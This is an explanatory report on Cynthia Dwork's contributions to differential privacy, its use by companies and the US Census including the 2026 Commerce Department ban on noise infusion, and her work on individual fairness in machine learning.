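# Cynthia Dwork's influence on privacy research, fair machine learning and her students and collaborators

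## How differential privacy was defined and taken up by researchers, 2003 to 2015

Cynthia Dwork is an American computer scientist at Harvard University. Outside theoretical computer science, she is best known for two ideas, differential privacy and individual fairness. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for statistics about people. It requires the output of a computation to be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Individual fairness, which dates from a 2011 paper, requires that people who are similar for the task at hand get similar probabilities of each outcome, such as getting a loan. She developed both with co-authors, and other people did much of the work that followed.

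Dwork's CV records a doctorate at Cornell in 1983, fifteen years at IBM's Almaden laboratory (1985 to 2000) and a year at Compaq. She joined Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley in October 2001 and has been a professor at Harvard since January 2017. She first worked on distributed computing, the study of how separate machines cooperate when messages arrive late and some machines fail. A 1988 paper on that problem, with Nancy Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer, won the Dijkstra Prize in 2007. In cryptography, she helped invent non-malleable encryption, which stops an attacker from turning one encrypted message into a related one. Harvard's *Pioneer of modern data privacy Cynthia Dwork wins National Medal of Science* also credits her with the first public-key system based on lattices, built with Miklós Ajtai. Dwork and her colleagues brought to statistics the cryptographer's method of first stating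 what an attacker knows and can do, then proving a limit on what the attacker can achieve.

### Rebuilding a database from its totals

Dinur and Nissim (2003) proved in *Revealing information while preserving privacy* that a hospital can reveal nearly everything about individual patients even if it publishes only totals and slightly alters them.

In their attack, the attacker knows everything about n patients except one yes-or-no fact each, such as whether they have a certain disease. He can ask the hospital how many patients of a given description have it, and each answer may be wrong by up to a fraction α of n. Suppose he asks about every possible subset of patients, which takes 2ⁿ questions, and then writes down any list of guesses that fits every answer to within αn. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a short proof that the list is wrong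 for at most 4αn patients. If it were wrong for more, then over 2αn of the mistakes would be of the same kind, for example sick patients marked as healthy. One of the questions was about exactly those patients. For that question, the true count and the guessed count differ by more than 2αn, which is impossible because both must lie within αn of the hospital's answer. So even if the answers are wrong by up to 5 percent of n, the attacker learns the fact correctly for at least 80 percent of patients.

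The first attack is impractical because it requires 2ⁿ questions. The second attack in the same paper needs only a number of random questions proportional to n, and it uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to quickly find a list that fits the answers. However, it works only when the errors are well below √n. For a million patients, √n is 1,000, so a large batch of counts that are each off by much less than 1,000 is unsafe. Statisticians already accept errors of roughly √n when they draw conclusions about a population from a sample of n people, which left some hope that useful statistics and privacy could coexist.

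Blocking this attack does not guarantee privacy, so researchers still needed to define what counted as safe. Cohen and colleagues point out that a hospital could discard a random half of its records and answer queries from the rest. No attacker could reconstruct the whole database, but the hospital might expose every patient in the half it kept.

### The definition

Dwork entered this line of work after the 2003 result. She wrote a paper with Nissim in 2004 and another with Avrim Blum, Frank McSherry and Nissim in 2005, a sequence that Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP (2022), a blog on theoretical computer science, sets out from an award citation. The two papers showed that a database can safely answer a limited number of questions, fewer than it has records, with noise below the sampling error. They dealt only with sums, and their definitions of privacy were awkward to work with. The cleaner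 definition came in 2006 from Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith, in the conference paper *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

M is the mechanism, the randomized procedure that turns data into a published output. D and D′ are any two databases that are identical except that one contains one additional person. S is any set of possible outputs, such as "a count between 90 and 95". Pr is the probability over the mechanism's random choices, with the data held fixed. The constant e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is a number that whoever runs the system chooses as a matter of policy. Because the inequality must hold for every such pair, in either order, the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. When ε is 0.01, one person's presence can change the probability of any result by at most about 1 percent. A smaller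 ε gives more privacy, but if ε is far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the database, the output depends too little on the data to provide useful statistics.

The authors first called this property "indistinguishability". According to the journal version of the paper (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), Michael Schroeder suggested the name "differential privacy", and Dwork first used it in a paper of her own in 2006.

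The journal version has two examples that help explain the choice of formula. In one, an observer who knows that Alice smokes learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung disease, and concludes that she is at high risk. Differential privacy limits only what he can learn from her taking part in the study, so it does not prevent this conclusion, which he would have reached even if she had stayed out.

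The other example shows why the definition compares probabilities by their ratio. In it, a mechanism publishes each person's full record with a probability of one in a thousand. Adding a person changes the probability of any result by at most 0.001, so the mechanism does very well by a standard based on differences, even though it exposes about a thousand people in a database of a million. It fails the ratio standard for every ε, because Alice's record can appear only if she is in the data.

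### A count with noise

To meet the definition, the 2006 paper adds random noise in proportion to a statistic's sensitivity, the most that adding or removing one person can change it. For a count of patients with a disease the sensitivity is 1. The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides:

density at y = (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ), with λ = sensitivity/ε

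If ε = 0.5, the scale λ is 1/0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation is 2√2, about 2.8. Suppose the true count is 101 with Alice and 100 without her, and the hospital publishes 103. With Alice, the noise had to be 2, which has density ¼·e^(−1), or about 0.092. Without her, it had to be 3, which has density ¼·e^(−1.5), or about 0.056. The ratio of these densities is e^0.5, about 1.65, and it cannot be larger for any published number. Anyone who sees "103" therefore has only weak evidence about Alice.

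The noise does not grow with the database, so the count is off by less than 6 in about 95 percent of cases, whether the hospital has a thousand patients or a million. In randomized response, an older technique from the social sciences, each person flips their own answer with a certain probability before reporting it. This can satisfy the same definition, but its error grows with the square root of the number of people. A histogram with ten thousand bars has a sensitivity of 1, just like a single count, because one person belongs to only one bar.

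Composition describes how privacy loss accumulates over several questions. If the hospital publishes two counts, each with its own noise at ε = 0.5, Alice's presence can change the probability of each answer by a factor of at most 1.65. The probability of the pair can therefore change by a factor of at most 1.65 × 1.65, or about 2.72, which is e¹. The epsilons add up, so ε can be treated as a budget. An attacker might try to average away the noise by asking for the same count 100 times, which would cut the standard deviation to about 0.28. But this would also bring the total ε to 50, and a curator with a sensible limit would have stopped answering long before then.

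The sum rule holds even when each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. It also holds across institutions. If two hospitals with some patients in common each publish at ε, the joint guarantee for those patients is 2ε, even if the hospitals do not coordinate. A second property, closure under post-processing, means that nothing anyone later does with a published answer can weaken the guarantee. The conference paper did not state either property in this general form, although its authors knew of both. The two properties probably mattered as much to the field as the definition did. A researcher could now prove that one small component was private and publish it, and others could build it into larger algorithms without redoing the proof. Many other natural definitions of privacy do not compose, so researchers using them could not build on one another's work in this way.

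### Four inventors

The names on the 2006 paper are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show who did what. The paper won the 2017 Gödel Prize, an annual award for outstanding papers in theoretical computer science, and EATCS's *2017 Gödel Prize* names all four researchers without singling anyone out. Two of their universities gave their own researcher more prominence. Georgetown University, where Nissim works, wrote that he "led research" on the concept. Harvard SEAS's *Dwork awarded Gödel Prize* called it Dwork's paper and then named the co-authors who shared the award. Neither university offered evidence that its researcher had contributed more.

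The publication record supports dividing the credit for differential privacy evenly among Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. Nissim had worked on the problem longest, having devised the 2003 attack with one co-author. Dwork had worked on it since 2004 and McSherry since 2005. Smith, then a postdoctoral fellow at the Weizmann Institute, had written a different privacy paper with Dwork and McSherry the year before. In 2022 the ACM's Kanellakis Award for the development of differential privacy went to all four and also to Blum and Dinur. Omer Reingold, a co-author of Dwork's since 1999, sat on the Gödel committee, so the Gödel Prize is better evidence of how to divide the credit than of how much credit the work deserves. Dwork's more individual contribution was publicizing the idea. She wrote the paper "Differential Privacy" and several surveys, and her CV lists invited talks on the subject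 to database researchers, statisticians and epidemiologists.

### Answering very many questions

The sum rule is safe, but it requires a lot of noise when there are many questions. If a total budget of ε = 1 is split evenly among 10,000 counting questions, each question gets 0.0001, and the noise on each answer has a scale of 10,000. In a database of 10,000 people, that much noise makes the answers useless. Tighter accounting helped, but for some years independent noise gave accurate answers only when there were fewer questions than people in the database.

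Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth found that a curator could answer far larger sets of questions if it had all of them in advance. In *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy-Preserving Data Analysis* (2010), Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum, both at Princeton, showed how to do this for questions that arrive one at a time and depend on earlier answers. They were younger colleagues of Dwork's, never her doctoral students.

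In their method, the curator keeps a made-up database beside the real one. It is a set of weights, initially equal, over all possible types of record. For each new question, the curator computes the true answer, adds Laplace noise, and compares the result with the made-up database's answer. If the two are close, she gives out the made-up answer. If they are far apart, she corrects the weights. When the made-up answer is too low, she raises the weight of every type of record that fits the question by a small factor and lowers the others. When it is too high, she does the reverse.

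Almost all the privacy loss comes from the corrections, because in every other round the analyst sees only the made-up database's answer. Hardt and Rothblum measure the distance between the made-up and real databases by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This distance starts at a limited value, falls by at least about 1/n with each correction, and cannot go below zero, so roughly n corrections are enough, however many questions the analyst asks.

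The resulting error, as a fraction of the database, is roughly proportional to (log k)/√n for k questions and n records, so going from a thousand questions to a million doubles it. Oded Goldreich, a complexity theorist, called this a "vast improvement" in his comments on the paper, while noting that Dwork, Rothblum and Salil Vadhan had already achieved a similar reduction for questions fixed beforehand. The method uses a slightly relaxed form of the guarantee. A serious practical drawback is that the computation for each question grows with the number of possible record types. Thirty yes-or-no attributes make about a billion types, and sixty make about a billion billion. Hardt later wrote a simpler version with Ligett and McSherry, and they reported in *A Simple and Practical Algorithm for Differentially Private Data Release* that it was more accurate on actual data sets than existing techniques.

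### The reusable holdout

The second result concerns how analysts test predictive models, not how they keep data secret. Analysts usually fit a model on a training set and check it on a separate holdout set. The first check is sound, but if the analyst changes the model after seeing the score and checks it again, the model now depends on the holdout data. It may then overfit, which means that it fits accidents of that sample and its score becomes a poor guide to performance on new data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, gives the example of machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly to one leaderboard and their scores rise while true performance does not.

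Dwork, Vitaly Feldman, Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Reingold and Roth saw that differential privacy limits this damage. Analysts overfit by picking up peculiarities of individual data points, and a differentially private answer hardly depends on any one point. They made the connection in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) and turned it into a tool in *The reusable holdout*, published in *Science* in August 2015. Statisticians already knew that stable procedures, whose output changes little when one data point changes, tend to generalize. But *The reusable holdout* explains that the earlier notions of stability did not compose, so a series of stable steps, each chosen in light of the last, could be unstable as a whole. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it had already been proved to compose.

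An analyst using their algorithm, Thresholdout, has no direct access to the holdout set. She submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the algorithm compares the quantity's average on the training set with its average on the holdout set. If the gap is below a slightly randomized threshold, she gets back the training figure, which she already knew. If the gap is larger, she gets the holdout figure plus Laplace noise. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of checks where the gap exceeds the threshold stays below roughly the square of that size.

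Dwork and her coauthors tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes that were random numbers, and a coin toss decided its label, so no classifier could truly beat 50 percent accuracy. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, kept those whose correlation had the same sign and enough strength in the holdout set, and built a classifier from the votes of the 500 strongest. With an ordinary holdout set, the reported accuracy averaged above 63 percent over 100 runs, because the analyst had used the same holdout records to choose attributes and then to grade the result. Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, removed this false improvement, though a reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 percentage points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak real link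 to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

This demonstration used synthetic data, and the proof does not quite cover it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, acknowledge that they ran the experiment with Gaussian noise and settings below what the theorem requires. The gap is large. For 1,000 checks, errors under 0.1, 95 percent confidence and the smallest possible allowance for overfitting, the constants in their theorem call for about 1.7 million holdout records. They did not intend those constants for direct use, and the theorem is useful because it shows how the required number of records grows.

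### A textbook, a journal and meetings

Dwork also worked for years to establish this research outside her own field. In 2005 she and the statistician Stephen Fienberg ran a workshop in Bertinoro, Italy, for computer scientists and statisticians, and they organized another on data confidentiality in 2007. She is a founding editor of the *Journal of Privacy and Confidentiality*, which dates from 2008. In March 2013 she helped run one meeting on differential privacy for economists and social scientists and another on law and policy at the Cardozo law school in New York. It is hard to say how many people these meetings persuaded, since a CV doesn't record the effects of the events it lists.

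The textbook's influence is easier to trace. Dwork and Roth published *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* in 2014, collecting the standard mechanisms and their proofs in one place. The one-paragraph proof in the 2015 holdout paper that Thresholdout is differentially private takes the guarantees for its two components from numbered theorems in the book and adds their privacy parameters together.

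## Differential privacy in companies and the US census, 2008 to 2026

In 2008, two years after the definition of differential privacy appeared, the US Census Bureau applied it to OnTheMap, a public website that shows where the people who work in an area live. Ashwin Machanavajjhala, Daniel Kifer, John Abowd, Johannes Gehrke and Lars Vilhuber designed the site's privacy protection. For each workplace, their method starts from the true number of workers living in each block, adds invented workers spread over many blocks, and draws made-up commuters from the mixture. The invented workers make it hard to tell whether any one real person is in the data. The designers accepted a relaxed guarantee, which can fail with a tiny probability, and an ε a little under 9. Dwork did not help design this protection or build the later systems at Google, Apple or the Bureau.

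### Randomizing answers before a company sees them

OnTheMap relies on a trusted curator: the Bureau holds the true records and adds noise when it publishes. Google and Apple began instead by having each browser or phone randomize its own data before sending it. The company never holds the true answers, so nobody can steal them from it.

The underlying technique is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose each person gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. If a share p of them have "yes" as their true answer, the expected share of "yes" reports is

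¾p + ¼(1 − p) = ¼ + ½p

If 40 percent of the reports are "yes", then p, the true share of "yes" answers, is about 30 percent. A single report proves little, because someone whose true answer is "yes" reports "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" still reports "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Randomizing each person's answer makes the count less accurate. With a million people, the estimated number of true "yes" answers has a standard deviation of about 870. If a trusted curator instead added Laplace noise to the true count at the same ε, the standard deviation would be about 1.3. A company with hundreds of millions of users can tolerate the larger error, but a hospital usually can't.

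In 2014 Úlfar Erlingsson and Vasyl Pihur of Google and Aleksandra Korolova of the University of Southern California published RAPPOR. Google used it in its Chrome browser to learn, for instance, which home pages users had, because unwanted software often changes that setting. Because randomized response works on yes-or-no answers, RAPPOR turns each web address into a row of bits, sets a few of them to 1, and randomizes every bit. The browser does this once for each value, stores the result, and adds a second layer of noise whenever it reports. If it randomized the true value afresh each time, Google could recover that value by averaging many reports. Richer answers have a weaker privacy guarantee. If each address sets two bits, two addresses can differ in four, and under the 3/4 rule ε rises from ln 3 to 4 ln 3, about 4.4.

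Apple followed in 2016 with a system, built by its own engineers, for learning which emoji and new words people type. It did not publish its ε at first. In 2017, Korolova, Jun Tang and colleagues reverse-engineered the Mac software and found an ε of 1 or 2 for each item sent, but up to 16 per day in total, with a new budget every day. By the sum rule for composition, the total could reach 480 in a month, which is too high to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Apple later published values between 2 and 8 per report, depending on the feature.

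*Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose your Epsilons!*, which Dwork wrote in 2019 with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan, criticized this secrecy. They interviewed people who had built differentially private systems and found no agreed way of choosing ε. A company could advertise differential privacy while choosing a value that gave almost no privacy, and customers could not tell. The three proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organizations would record their ε values and their reasons for choosing them. Some later data releases stated the value. Google, for example, gave an ε of 2.64 per user per day for its 2020 reports on movement during the pandemic.

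Google also published the ε of VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters released in September 2025. It trained the model with a method that Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google had described in 2016. For each batch of training text, the method limits how much any one example can change the model's parameters, which fixes the sensitivity, and then adds noise to the combined change. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, but the guarantee covers a stretch of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) rather than a person, so a fact that appears in many documents gets much less protection. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with the openings of training texts. The privacy protection reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier.

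### The Bureau attacks its own tables

The Bureau relied on swapping for the censuses of 1990 to 2010, exchanging the records of similar households in different places. Its researchers then tried to rebuild the 2010 records from the published tables, using the logic of Dinur and Nissim's attack. The Bureau had published billions of totals, each of which is an equation about the people in an area. According to The Markup, the researchers reconstructed the geography, sex, age and ethnicity of 46 percent of the population. They linked these records to commercial databases and re-identified more than 52 million people, about 17 percent of the country.

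Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the experiment had no control group. In a block with many residents, a random guess at an age and sex will often match somebody, and their simulation suggested that chance could explain most of the Bureau's matches. This was a fair criticism of the 46 percent figure, and Travis Dick, Dwork, Michael Kearns, Aaron Roth and others answered it in 2023 with a new attack and baselines for comparison. Their program ranked its reconstructed records by how likely they were to be real. The top-ranked records were much more accurate than guesses based only on the general makeup of the population, so the published tables were leaking individual records.

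### Adding noise from the nation down to the block

Abowd had by then become the Bureau's chief scientist. He, Kifer, Machanavajjhala and many Bureau colleagues built the TopDown Algorithm for the 2020 Census. It adds random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to counts for the nation and for each state, county, tract, block group and block. Measuring each level separately keeps errors from accumulating in the totals for larger areas. If the Bureau added noise only to blocks, the total for a state with 200,000 blocks would have an error about 450 times that of one block.

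The noisy counts do not add up, and some are negative. The program therefore starts with the nation and finds the non-negative whole numbers that best fit the noisy counts. It then divides them among the states and repeats the process down to census blocks. State populations stay exact because they determine seats in Congress.

The correction step adds its own bias, which tends to shrink large counts and inflate small ones. For example, an area might have 100 people in one block and none in the other four. The noisy counts might be 99, 3, −2, 1 and −4. The closest non-negative numbers that add up to 100 are 98, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the full block is two people short and an empty block has two residents. Such errors can look absurd. Michael Wines of *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that the census had given 14 residents to a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river.

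In 2021, Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested how a trial version of the system would affect redistricting. They found that it systematically undercounted precincts with a mix of races or parties, and that it would probably break the rule that electoral districts must have equal populations. Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues had more reassuring results with reconstructed Texas data. They could still draw balanced districts and detect racially polarized voting. Alabama sued to stop the system, but a federal court refused to block it.

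Kenny's group also showed that they could still predict people's race from their surnames and neighborhoods using the noisy data, and questioned how much privacy the noise gave. Bun, Desfontaines and Dwork replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that such a prediction comes from a general relationship between name, place and ethnicity. If a woman moves to another neighborhood, the prediction changes even though her race does not. Their reply makes the same point as the smoking example, and it seems right.

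Dwork partly agreed with the critics about accuracy. Dwork, Greenwood and King (2021), in *There’s a simple solution to the latest census fight*, stressed that people will respond to future censuses only if they trust the Bureau to keep their answers confidential. The three, who are a computer scientist, an election lawyer and a political scientist, also organized a letter asking the Bureau to publish the uncorrected noisy counts so that analysts could account for the noise themselves. The Bureau did so in 2023. Kenny's group then found that these counts were too noisy to use directly, but that the corrected figures were about as accurate as they would have been with swapping. The errors were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people.

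### What ε = 19.61 means

Other critics thought the protection too weak. The Bureau had announced an ε of 19.61 for the redistricting data. Taken literally, this lets one person's record change the probability of an output by a factor of e^19.61, about 330 million. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, show that much of this figure comes from how the Bureau reported its guarantee.

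The Bureau measured privacy loss in another unit, ρ, which suits Gaussian noise, and the total was about 2.63. It then converted ρ to ε separately for people (17.14) and housing units (2.47), with a small allowance δ of 10⁻¹⁰ added to the right-hand side of the definition, and summed the results to get 19.61. Converting the combined ρ in one step gives 17.44. Either figure omits most of what the original guarantee promises.

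To recover it, Terada and colleagues consider an attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to two databases that differ in one person's record and uses the published data to decide between them. The table gives the attacker's highest possible chance of detecting that record at three false-alarm rates, and the plain ε that would impose the same limit.

| False alarms | Highest detection rate | Equivalent ε |
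|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 4.25 |
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 96% | 3.18 |

These figures are upper limits. Terada and colleagues approximated the noise the Bureau actually used and found a detection rate of 49 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that false-alarm rate, random guessing would detect 1 percent, and an ε of 0.5 would cap detection at 1.7 percent. The census guarantee is therefore much stronger than 19.61 suggests, but much weaker than in textbook examples. It also doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from figures the Bureau published without noise.

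### The Commerce Department's ban

On June 4, 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes the Bureau, prohibited all of this. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. The two agencies may no longer use "noise infusion", which the order defines as modifying a dataset by adding random values. They should prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, such as by rounding or grouping ages into ranges. They should suppress a figure, or withhold it, only as a last resort.

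The Department makes "accurate and objective information" a primary objective and treats any added noise as inconsistent with it. In August the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* added that noise had raised concerns about whether the statistics were trustworthy. Bureau leaders also defended the order at a statistics conference in Boston on August 2. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart 2026) reports one argument for the change, which is that users can see when a figure is missing or rounded but cannot see noise. This argument is stronger against swapping, whose details the Bureau kept secret, than against differential privacy, whose noise levels it published.

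The Bureau can't return to its 2010 methods, because its August guidance counts swapping as noise infusion, along with some uses of synthetic data. Products already published won't change, and outside researchers may still use noise in work that carries a disclaimer. Hart notes that the Bureau's internal rules still allow rounding up or down at random in products other than the 2030 Census, with case-by-case approval. The employment statistics behind OnTheMap, the oldest of these systems, also keep their noise for now, because about a dozen states require it in their data-sharing agreements.

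Accounts differ on how much data the public will lose. Hart, who runs the nonprofit Data Foundation and attended the Boston session, was assured that the Bureau would discontinue no products. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) cites attendees' notes in which officials confirmed that entire data sets would disappear. Both accounts could be partly right, since the Bureau could keep a product but publish fewer tables in it. The Bureau concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

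The order first affected the American Community Survey, a yearly survey that supplies local figures on income, housing and commuting. On August 4 the Census Bureau (2026) announced it could not yet set a date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still assessing the order. On September 4 The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to Secretary Howard Lutnick asking for a timely release. The Census Bureau's *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026) came out on October 29. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward releasing the next five-year estimates, which cover smaller places, in January 2027. The first five-year file that fully complies with the order will not appear until 2029.

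### Two towns and four firms

In July 2026 Dwork and six co-signers, including Abowd and her 2006 co-author Adam Smith, responded to the order in *An American privacy emergency*, a guest post on Scott Aaronson's blog. The post includes an example meant to show that coarsening can fail even when an agency applies it in good faith.

A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The Bureau may not reveal any firm's number of employees, so it publishes only totals that combine two firms. The post leaves the numbers open. Suppose the North Bend brewery has 12 employees and its bottler 5, while the South Bend brewery has 20 and its bottler 8. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The five published totals are then:

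| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| A: both firms in North Bend | 17 |
| B: both firms in South Bend | 28 |
| C: both breweries | 32 |
| D: both bottlers | 13 |
| E: both publicly owned firms | 20 |

The first four totals do not reveal any firm's size. They fit any number of employees at the North Bend brewery from 4 to 17. For example, they would be the same if that brewery had 13 employees, its bottler 4, the South Bend brewery 19 and its bottler 9. The fifth total, E, makes it possible to calculate all four sizes. C and E each add a different South Bend firm to the North Bend brewery, and B is the sum of those two South Bend firms. The North Bend brewery therefore has (C + E − B)/2 = (32 + 20 − 28)/2 = 12 employees, and subtraction gives the other three sizes. An official who approved the totals one at a time would have seen nothing wrong.

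Noise prevents this exact solution. If the Bureau had published 34, 17 and 29 for C, E and B, the same formula would give 11, and a rival could not tell how far off that was. But if the noise were only a few employees, the rival could still estimate the brewery's size. Hiding a firm's size takes noise comparable to the size itself, which is one reason business statistics are harder to protect than counts of people.

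The example is also a little unfair, because the order permits rounding as well as grouping. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest 5, a rival could conclude only that the brewery had between 7 and 13 employees. But Dinur and Nissim's attack works on rounded totals too, so as the Bureau publishes more overlapping totals, it must round them more coarsely or accept that someone can work out the records. This trade-off supports the co-signers' broader conclusion, that the order will bring less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, better than the example of the two towns does.

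They also accuse the administration of acting from political interest. Their main evidence is an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought. In it, the group complains that under differential privacy, even with a citizenship question on the census, "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals". Federal law already forbids the Bureau to publish data that identifies individuals, so the group is objecting to a protection that works as intended. The explainer does not prove what the Commerce Department intended, and Bureau officials in Boston denied any political aim.

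Some readers of the post defended the Department's concern about accuracy. One, Simon Kissane, pointed to Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish town in New York where the 2020 Census shows 17 Native Americans. He doubted the figure and complained that nobody outside the Bureau could tell whether it was noise, a mistake or the truth. Aaronson agreed that such results are a real drawback of the method and that its supporters could explain it better.

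The co-signers asked readers to contact Congress and to save copies of the government's technical documents, some of which had already gone offline. Dwork also wrote an editorial for *The Boston Globe* that summer with Ruth Greenwood, and on October 1 she spoke on a Harvard panel about the census (transcript in Hardy 2026, *Counted*). Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to federal agencies to question the technical evidence for the order and ask whether the Department had consulted experts, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?* The order remains in force. The Bureau plans to publish trial data made without noise in the second half of 2027 and to use public comments when it decides in 2028 how to protect the 2030 Census.

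## Fairness through awareness and the start of a research community, 2011 to 2018

Dwork turned to fairness when she was looking for another problem with a social purpose. In a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, she recalled expecting algorithms to help decide which advertisements people see, who gets a loan and who gets into college. A long discussion with the computer scientist Amos Fiat started the project. Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Toniann Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel posted the resulting paper in April 2011 and presented it at a conference in 2012.

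*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) takes its main example from a *Wall Street Journal* report about an online tracking network. The network put each visitor to a website into one of 66 groups, such as "White Picket Fences" for younger families on middle incomes, and Capital One used the group to choose which credit card to show. A lender could use such a system to steer members of a minority toward worse offers, which is illegal.

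### Two obvious remedies and why they fail

A lender can't ensure fairness by deleting race, sex and similar attributes from its data, because the remaining data often reveal them. Dwork and her co-authors cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual orientation of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting the orientation he listed on his own profile would not have hidden it. Banks that refused to lend in certain neighborhoods, a practice called redlining, could likewise exclude Black customers without asking anyone's race.

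Ignoring group membership can also cause mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the most talented students in a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the majority does the opposite. An employer who looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong members of the minority. To find the right ones, the employer has to know which group each student belongs to and what choosing a field means in that group. Dwork told Quanta that the "awareness" in the title is awareness of such cultural differences.

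Another remedy is to require equal acceptance rates, known as statistical parity. This is the simplest kind of group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal across groups. But a firm can meet this requirement and still treat people badly. Suppose 100 people from a minority and 100 from the majority apply for jobs, and 20 in each group are qualified. The firm hires the 20 qualified majority applicants and 20 minority applicants picked at random, about four of whom are qualified. Both acceptance rates are 20 percent, but the firm has rejected about 16 qualified minority applicants and hired about 16 unqualified ones. It can later cite those poor hires as a reason not to recruit from that group. "Fairness Through Awareness" calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which can result from malice or carelessness.

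### Comparing people two at a time

Dwork and her co-authors proposed individual fairness instead. It starts from a similarity metric, a function d that gives the distance between any two people for a given task, with 0 meaning that they are alike in every way that matters. The classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. For every pair of people x and y, the classifier must satisfy

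D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. When the only outcomes are yes and no, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two approval probabilities. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1 and have approval chances of 0.70 and 0.55, their chances differ by 0.15, which is more than their distance, so the lender is breaking the condition. The lender could fix this by raising the second applicant's chance to 0.60, lowering the first's to 0.65, or adjusting both.

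One pair of people is enough to prove a violation of individual fairness. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any individual notion of fairness should allow such a finite proof. In practice, applicants can't supply it because each sees only a yes or a no, so someone with access to the probabilities behind the decisions has to check.

The condition also rules out sharp cutoffs. If a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 650 and rejects everyone else, the chance of approval jumps from 0 to 1 between two nearly identical people. The lender would instead have to raise the probability gradually with the score, leaving some decisions to chance. Legal scholars have objected that the condition would also forbid a minimum driving age.

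Many classifiers satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance, and the lender may choose whichever suits it best. Suppose it expects to earn $100 by lending to Maria and to lose $60 by lending to Tom, and they are at distance 0.1. Left alone, it would approve Maria, refuse Tom and earn $100. Under the condition, it chooses approval probabilities p for Maria and q for Tom to make

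100p − 60q

as large as possible, with p and q between 0 and 1 and no more than 0.1 apart. The best choice is p = 1 and q = 0.9, which earns $46 on average. If lending to Tom would lose $150, the best choice would be p = 0.1 and q = 0, and Maria would usually be refused because she resembles a bad risk.

The lender's goal and all the limits are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently. A thousand applicants give 499,500 pairs to compare. The lender chooses its own goal, so a lender seeking customers with good credit and one seeking customers with poor credit could use the same metric.

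### When the two kinds of fairness agree

Individual fairness sometimes produces equal acceptance rates across groups. For two groups of equal size, each member of one can be paired with a member of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This smallest average is called the earthmover distance. If it is 0.05, the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because the chances of acceptance for two people in a pair can differ by no more than the distance between them. Dwork and her co-authors proved that when no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair classifier produces a difference in acceptance rates equal to the earthmover distance.

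If the groups are far apart, for example because one has much lower test scores, the condition allows very unequal acceptance rates. For such cases the paper proposes "fair affirmative action", which requires equal rates and keeps the condition within each group but relaxes it between groups. The method matches each member of one group with members of the other, keeping the total distance small, and gives that member the same chances as the matches. Dwork compared the result to the policy in Texas, which guarantees the top students at every high school a place at a state university.

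### The same formula as differential privacy

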